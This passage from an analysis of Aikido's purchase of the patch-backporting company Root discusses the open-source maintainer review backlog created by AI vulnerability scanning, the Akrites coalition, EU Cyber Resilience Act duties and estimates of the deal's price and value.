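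A fix would be worth even more to a project that has not repaired the flaw at all. In *Fix Unpatchable Base Image Vulnerabilities*, a page about the earlier partnership, Aikido offered to fix critical CVEs "even if upstream maintainers haven't". But Root usually waits for an official fix before it starts work, so it may have few such fixes to contribute.

### Why review is the bottleneck

AI has made it much easier to find flaws, but a person who knows the code still has to judge each report. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives about 70. If each takes two hours, the monthly work has grown from 18 hours to 140, close to a full-time job.

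In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, described the Linux kernel's private security list as "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. Maintainers used to complain mainly about worthless reports, but they cannot simply delete many of the newer ones, because those describe real flaws.

The best public data come from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which since April 2026 has given selected organisations access to a powerful model for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives VulnCheck's count of the ledger as it stood on 2 November:

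| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

Only about 4% of the valid flaws that Anthropic had reported were marked fixed. At two hours each, judging the other 4,866 would take one person more than five years of working time, not counting the time to write and release fixes.

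The ledger almost certainly undercounts fixes. Anthropic updates it in occasional batches, and in September Garrity noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings while the ledger showed 202. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a later figure of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, or about 12%, so most of the reported flaws still had no confirmed fix. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's review against the dashboard and concluded that Anthropic's figures support only part of the criticism. He adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that Glasswing's partners find and fix in their own software.

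Anthropic also has a backlog of possible flaws to review. Its models had found more than 29,000 by October, but people had checked only about 6,000, according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic now lets maintainers request a free scan and check the results themselves, and it has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for all its findings.

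Sending fixes back moves the work to the maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes 34 published reports about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Curl's developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on the other nine.

Delays also create duplicates. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between early September and early November. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding sits unreported, the more likely someone else is to report or fix the flaw first.

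A backport from Aikido would be easier to handle than a bare report, because it concerns a confirmed flaw and comes with code. But the maintainer still has to read it, and nobody on the team may remember the old version well. If the maintainers had never planned to fix that version, the contribution adds to their work. Aikido could help more by also paying for review. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes one way to do this, in which a Linux Foundation fund pays security engineers to work inside open-source communities such as Node.js, PHP and the Linux kernel. The engineers check findings before passing them on and help write the fixes.

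Maintainers may soon have less time to fix flaws, because Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical ones in January 2027. If it publishes details after 30 days whether or not a fix exists, more flaws will become public before maintainers have repaired them. Aikido's customers would be exposed too, since Root would often have no upstream fix to backport.

### Akrites, a shared alternative

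On 25 June 2026, five days before Aikido's announcement, the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports many large open-source projects, launched Akrites to coordinate this work. Its founders include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Red Hat, Citi, JPMorganChase and Aikido's competitor Chainguard. Neither Aikido nor Root was a founder, and there is no public sign that Aikido has joined since.

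Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* that members pay a fee and lend between one and ten engineers. Alpha-Omega provides the initial funding. A shared team takes in reports, removes duplicates, confirms the flaws, works on fixes and coordinates when everyone publishes. Perron (2026), who directs the team, explains in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, a thread on a security mailing list, that it will normally have a patch ready before it discloses a flaw and will try to involve maintainers early.

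Akrites handles undisclosed flaws in confidence. Its founders argue in *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* (2026) that each additional organisation that knows about an unpatched flaw makes a leak more likely. They also want to measure success by how many systems install a patch, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from a published fix. Aikido's patched builds could help increase that number.

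Akrites will not help teams that use abandoned versions. It promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages, but only to get fixes into the latest version. Some programmers feared that it would also take over from maintainers who were too slow. Wheeler (2026), a Linux Foundation employee who does not work on Akrites, replied that this role applies only when a package has no active maintainer. Bootstrap has active maintainers, so a team using version 3 would get no help from Akrites.

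Akrites's known results are modest. By 19 August, it had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates, and had a first draft of its tools. It expected to start taking automated reports in September. It is unclear whether Akrites met that date or how many fixes it has delivered.

Akrites is one of several initiatives of this kind. Technology and financial firms announced at least five within about two months, including one led by Chainguard and another by IBM and Red Hat. If each sends its own fix for the same flaw, maintainers will have to compare several patches instead of reviewing one.

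### The Cyber Resilience Act

A European Union law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will make some sharing compulsory. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component. If the manufacturer has developed a fix, it must also share the relevant code or documentation with them.

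This duty is broader than Aikido's promise because it is not limited to flaws that are critical or under attack. But the manufacturer only has to share the fix with the maintainer, not the public, and the maintainer does not have to accept it.

The regulation, as the EU adopted it in 2024, takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The regulation enters into force, but most duties do not apply yet |
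| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws in their products to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties apply, including the duty to report component flaws to maintainers and share fixes |

The law applies to companies that sell or commercially supply software or connected devices in the EU under their own name, wherever they are based. It does not treat volunteers who publish free code outside any business as manufacturers, and foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties. An ordinary website is not a product under the Act, so the bakery would have no duty to share anything. The ordering service would probably have that duty if it also sold shops an app for taking orders.

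Aikido sells software in the EU, and its patched packages probably count as products. If they do, from December 2027 it would have to share many more fixes than it has promised to. It is less clear whether a manufacturer that buys a patch would have to share it, because Article 13(6) refers to fixes the manufacturer has developed. Root's clause on using diffs for "internal" purposes adds to the doubt. A company that plans to put Aikido's patched builds in a product should settle this with Aikido before the duty begins.

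## Judging the price Aikido paid

Neither company has disclosed the price. Calcalist estimated it at $70 million to $100 million without naming a source, and later reports, including The Next Web's, repeated that estimate. Forbes Belgium's *Het Forbes startupnieuws in Vlaanderen* (2026), a monthly round-up of startup news, put the price above $50 million and called the deal Aikido's largest purchase so far. This is compatible with Calcalist's estimate, but Forbes Belgium names no source either.

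### What the estimate may include

A buyer can pay for a startup in cash, in its own shares, or with later payments that depend on sales. It may also promise money to employees who stay for a few years, and press estimates sometimes count these retention payments as part of the price. The actual split is unknown, but if Aikido paid Root's owners $70 million and set aside $30 million for retention, a reporter could fairly give the price as $70 million or $100 million, the two ends of Calcalist's range.

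Aikido probably did not pay entirely in cash, because $100 million is more than the roughly $85 million that Calcalist says it had ever raised. Drimble's *Gentse unicorn Aikido combineert snelle groei met boekhoudkundig verlies* (2026), a short news summary from August, reports that most of the recently raised capital was still on Aikido's balance sheet "despite two acquisitions". If that capital was the $60 million raised in January and Root was one of the two acquisitions, Aikido had spent less than $30 million of it. This is weak evidence, because the summary does not name the acquisitions and may refer to the 2025 accounts.

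The split matters because Aikido's valuation has risen so much since. If Root's owners took $70 million in shares at the January price, those shares would have been worth more than $200 million by December. The deal would then have cost Aikido's other shareholders far more than the estimate.

### What the price can be compared with

Reports also differ on how much money Root had raised. Calcalist says about $31 million, while SiliconANGLE says $37.6 million, including a $31 million round in 2022 that Insight Partners and StepStone Group led. Calcalist probably counted only the 2022 round, so $37.6 million is the better total.

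| Price compared with | At $70 million | At $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| The $37.6 million Root had raised | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| Root's staff of about 25 | $2.8 million each | $4 million each |
| Aikido's $1 billion valuation in January 2026 | 7% | 10% |

The comparison with money raised suggests that Root was not desperate to sell. It does not show the investors' return, because they owned only part of the company. If they owned 60% and everyone shared the price in proportion, they would have received $42 million to $60 million, a modest gain on money that had mostly been invested for four years. Root had also spent some of the $37.6 million on its old slimming business, which was probably worth little to Aikido.

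Price per employee is most useful when a buyer mainly wants the staff. Aikido had around 170 employees in January, according to Belga News Agency's *Ghent cyber firm Aikido becomes Belgian tech unicorn after $60m funding round*, so its investors valued it at about $5.9 million per employee. Aikido paid less per employee for Root, but a company whose AI agents do much of the work can have few employees whether or not its product sells.

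The 7% to 10% roughly measures how much of its value Aikido was risking. It is probably a little too high, since the valuation was more than five months old and Aikido was growing quickly. A company can also overpay for something that costs only a small part of its value.

All three ratios leave out Root's revenue, which is not public. Belga News Agency reports that Aikido reached $20 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, in 2025. Investors therefore valued Aikido at about 50 times that revenue. This table shows how much revenue Root would have needed to justify its price at the same multiple, and at two lower ones:

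| Price as a multiple of revenue | Revenue needed for $70 million | Revenue needed for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 times | $1.4 million | $2 million |
| 20 times | $3.5 million | $5 million |
| 10 times | $7 million | $10 million |

At Root's list price of $3,950 a year per container image, annual revenue of $1.4 million would take about 350 images and $10 million would take about 2,500. A company with a few large customers could have either, so the price Aikido paid could look cheap or expensive depending on Root's actual revenue.

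### What Aikido would have to earn

Suppose Aikido wants to recover the price in five years, and each of Root's 25 employees costs $250,000 a year. Without interest or other costs, patched packages and images would have to bring in $20 million to $26 million a year. That is at least as much as Aikido's recurring revenue in 2025.

The target is less daunting when divided among customers. BigID's six images would cost $23,700 a year at list price, so Aikido would need roughly 850 to 1,100 customers of that size, or about 1% of the 100,000 teams it claimed at the time. Many of those teams pay nothing, though, and a small company may have only one or two images. Aikido would also benefit if patched builds led customers to buy the rest of its platform or kept them from leaving, but outsiders could not easily measure that benefit.

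### Why buy Root?

Aikido already depended on Root. Under their partnership, Aikido hosted the repaired base images but Root maintained them, according to *Root*. If a rival had bought Root, Aikido might have lost a feature its customers used. Root was also looking for other partners, and announced an expansion to "the Entire Security Ecosystem" in the title of its July 2025 press release. As Root's owner, Aikido can decide which competitors may sell the patches.

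The partnership gave Aikido almost a year of evidence that other buyers lacked. Aikido could see how often customers accepted Root's images and how often they complained afterwards. This is a good reason to take Aikido's judgement seriously. However, Aikido has not published the evidence, and it concerned images, not libraries.

Aikido also had an economic reason to buy Root. Once Root has written and checked a patch for Bootstrap, delivering it to another thousand customers costs very little, and Aikido had far more potential customers than Root. A wider partnership could have reached the same customers, but Aikido would have had to share the income.

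Building its own system would probably have been cheaper for Aikido, but slower. At $250,000 per employee a year, a team of 25 working for two years would cost $12.5 million. On that assumption, Aikido paid at least $57 million extra to have a working product immediately, along with Root's stored patches, customers and experienced team. That could be worthwhile in a market that moves this fast, but it is a lot to pay to save two years.

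The backlog of unfixed open-source flaws and the speed of attacks also create demand for Root's work. Aikido says that attempts to exploit two PHP flaws in October reached the tens of thousands within 45 minutes of disclosure (Stanciuc, 2026, *Belgium’s Aikido Security raises $370M at $4B valuation for AI cyber defence*). Few teams write and test a patch by hand that quickly, and even the 15 to 40 minutes Root says it takes would barely be fast enough.

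Some customers may save much more than they pay. Root says SixWorks, an IBM company, avoided more than $300,000 in projected costs of moving to new base images. That would pay for about 76 images for a year at list price. The actual saving depends on what the migration would have cost.

### Reasons for doubt

Root's competitors can also use the AI that makes its product possible. In the academic test described earlier, the repairs that were repeatedly attacked cost $2.09 each in model fees. At that rate, Root's roughly 20 new backports a day would cost about $15,000 a year. A rival could easily afford that, and so could many customers.

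AI may become more expensive, but that would do little to keep competitors out. Forbes Belgium reports that some startups now receive bills for thousands of euros as AI companies move from cheap subscriptions to usage-based pricing. But even if prices rose tenfold, Root's hypothetical bill would be $150,000, less than the assumed cost of one employee.

Competitors would find it harder to copy the testing and review around the model. Root's advantage depends on doing that work better than others, and outsiders cannot yet judge whether it does. AI agents are also improving at this work, so a head start bought in June 2026 could lose its value quickly. Aikido wrote in its December funding announcement that models "could barely get through a login page" a year earlier.

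Lode Uytterschaut, who runs the Belgian startup programme Start it @KBC, told Forbes Belgium that startups now fail mostly because, with AI, they face many more competitors working on the same problem. Root already competes with TuxCare and Socket, and with AI systems that adapt applications to new releases and so reduce the need for backports.

Aikido also bought Root's team of 25 people. If several of them left, Aikido would keep the code and stored patches but could lose the knowledge of why the difficult patches work. Retention payments would reduce this risk, which is another reason the unknown split matters.

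### Aikido's earlier purchases

Aikido's three purchases in 2025 show how it uses the companies it buys. It did not publish their prices, so there is no way to tell from them whether it paid more than usual for Root.

Trag's team joined Aikido in the summer of 2025. In *Trag is now part of Aikido*, Lawrence welcomes four people by name and says they had helped build Aikido Code Quality, which was already open to early users. SiliconANGLE's *Allseek and Haicker join Aikido to transform penetration testing* (2025) dates the other two purchases to 24 September and says Aikido wanted a larger share of the $6 billion market for penetration testing, in which experts attack a customer's systems to find weaknesses. In *Allseek and Haicker are joining Aikido*, Lawrence names five people who joined to build Aikido Attack.

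Allseek, like Root, had worked with Aikido before the purchase, when its team ran Aikido's first penetration test. In all three cases, Aikido took in a few specialists and turned their work into a feature of its platform. Root fits this pattern but is a much bigger commitment, with nearly three times as many people as the nine people Lawrence names. It also requires more continuing work, because Aikido has to keep maintaining the patches. A faulty patch goes into the customer's software, whereas a faulty code review wastes a programmer's time.

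### Other purchases with published prices

Two security deals from around the same time have published prices, but neither company sold patched packages:

| Buyer | Company bought | What it sells | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreatModeler | IriusRisk | Tools for finding security weaknesses in a software design | More than $100 million |
| CrowdStrike | Onum | Software that filters and routes security data | $290 million |

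ThreatModeler paid over $100 million for IriusRisk (Schwartz, *Invictus-backed cybersecurity company ThreatModeler acquires competitor IriusRisk for over $100 million*, 2026), and CrowdStrike paid $290 million for Onum (Fortune, *George Kurtz on CrowdStrike’s $290 million Onum acquisition and cybersecurity M&A*, 2025). IriusRisk is the closer match to Root because it also sells to teams that build software. But ThreatModeler was buying a direct competitor and could expect to gain its customers, while Aikido was mainly adding a product.

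Judging by the two deals, Root's estimated price was not unusually high for a specialist security company. It is still unclear whether the price was fair, because two purchases are too few to establish a market price and the companies may have had very different revenues. A better comparison would be the sale of another backport supplier whose price and revenue were both published.

### The funding round of December 2026

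On 3 December 2026, Aikido announced that it had raised another $370 million at a valuation of $4 billion, four times the January figure. PSG Equity, an existing investor, led the round. The new investors included Headline, Macquarie Capital, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the growth fund of the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan. Aikido has now raised more than $450 million, according to Riley.

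Root's estimated price is 1.8% to 2.5% of Aikido's new valuation. This makes the purchase easier to afford in hindsight, but it is not evidence that Root caused the valuation to rise.

Aikido's revenue growth could explain the increase in its valuation without Root. The company says its revenue has grown fivefold since January. If that growth started from the $20 million in recurring revenue that Belga News Agency reported, Aikido now has about $100 million, above its target of $60 million. Its valuation would then be 40 times revenue, down from 50 times in January. Some of the new revenue may come from Root's products, but Aikido has not said how much.

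Investors were also paying high prices for other security companies. *Cloud security startup Upwind raises $400M at $3.8B valuation as revenue quadruples* (Riley, 2026) describes a similar round in October. Method Security, which helps large organisations test their own networks by attacking them, raised $140 million at a $1.4 billion valuation on the same day as Aikido.

Aikido plans to spend the new money on security for company devices and cloud systems, including cloud infrastructure that repairs itself. It also plans to grow from 400 employees to more than 700 in 2027. Riley's report on the round mentions neither Root nor Aikido Libraries, but a short funding report can't cover everything a company sells, so the omission doesn't show that the product is failing.

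As of early December, there were no public sales or usage figures for Libraries. The most useful figures would be the number of customers who pay for it, the revenue it adds and the share of customers who renew after a year. The first annual renewals are due in mid-2027. A count of teams with access would be much less useful, because every Aikido customer had access from the first day, according to manda.be.
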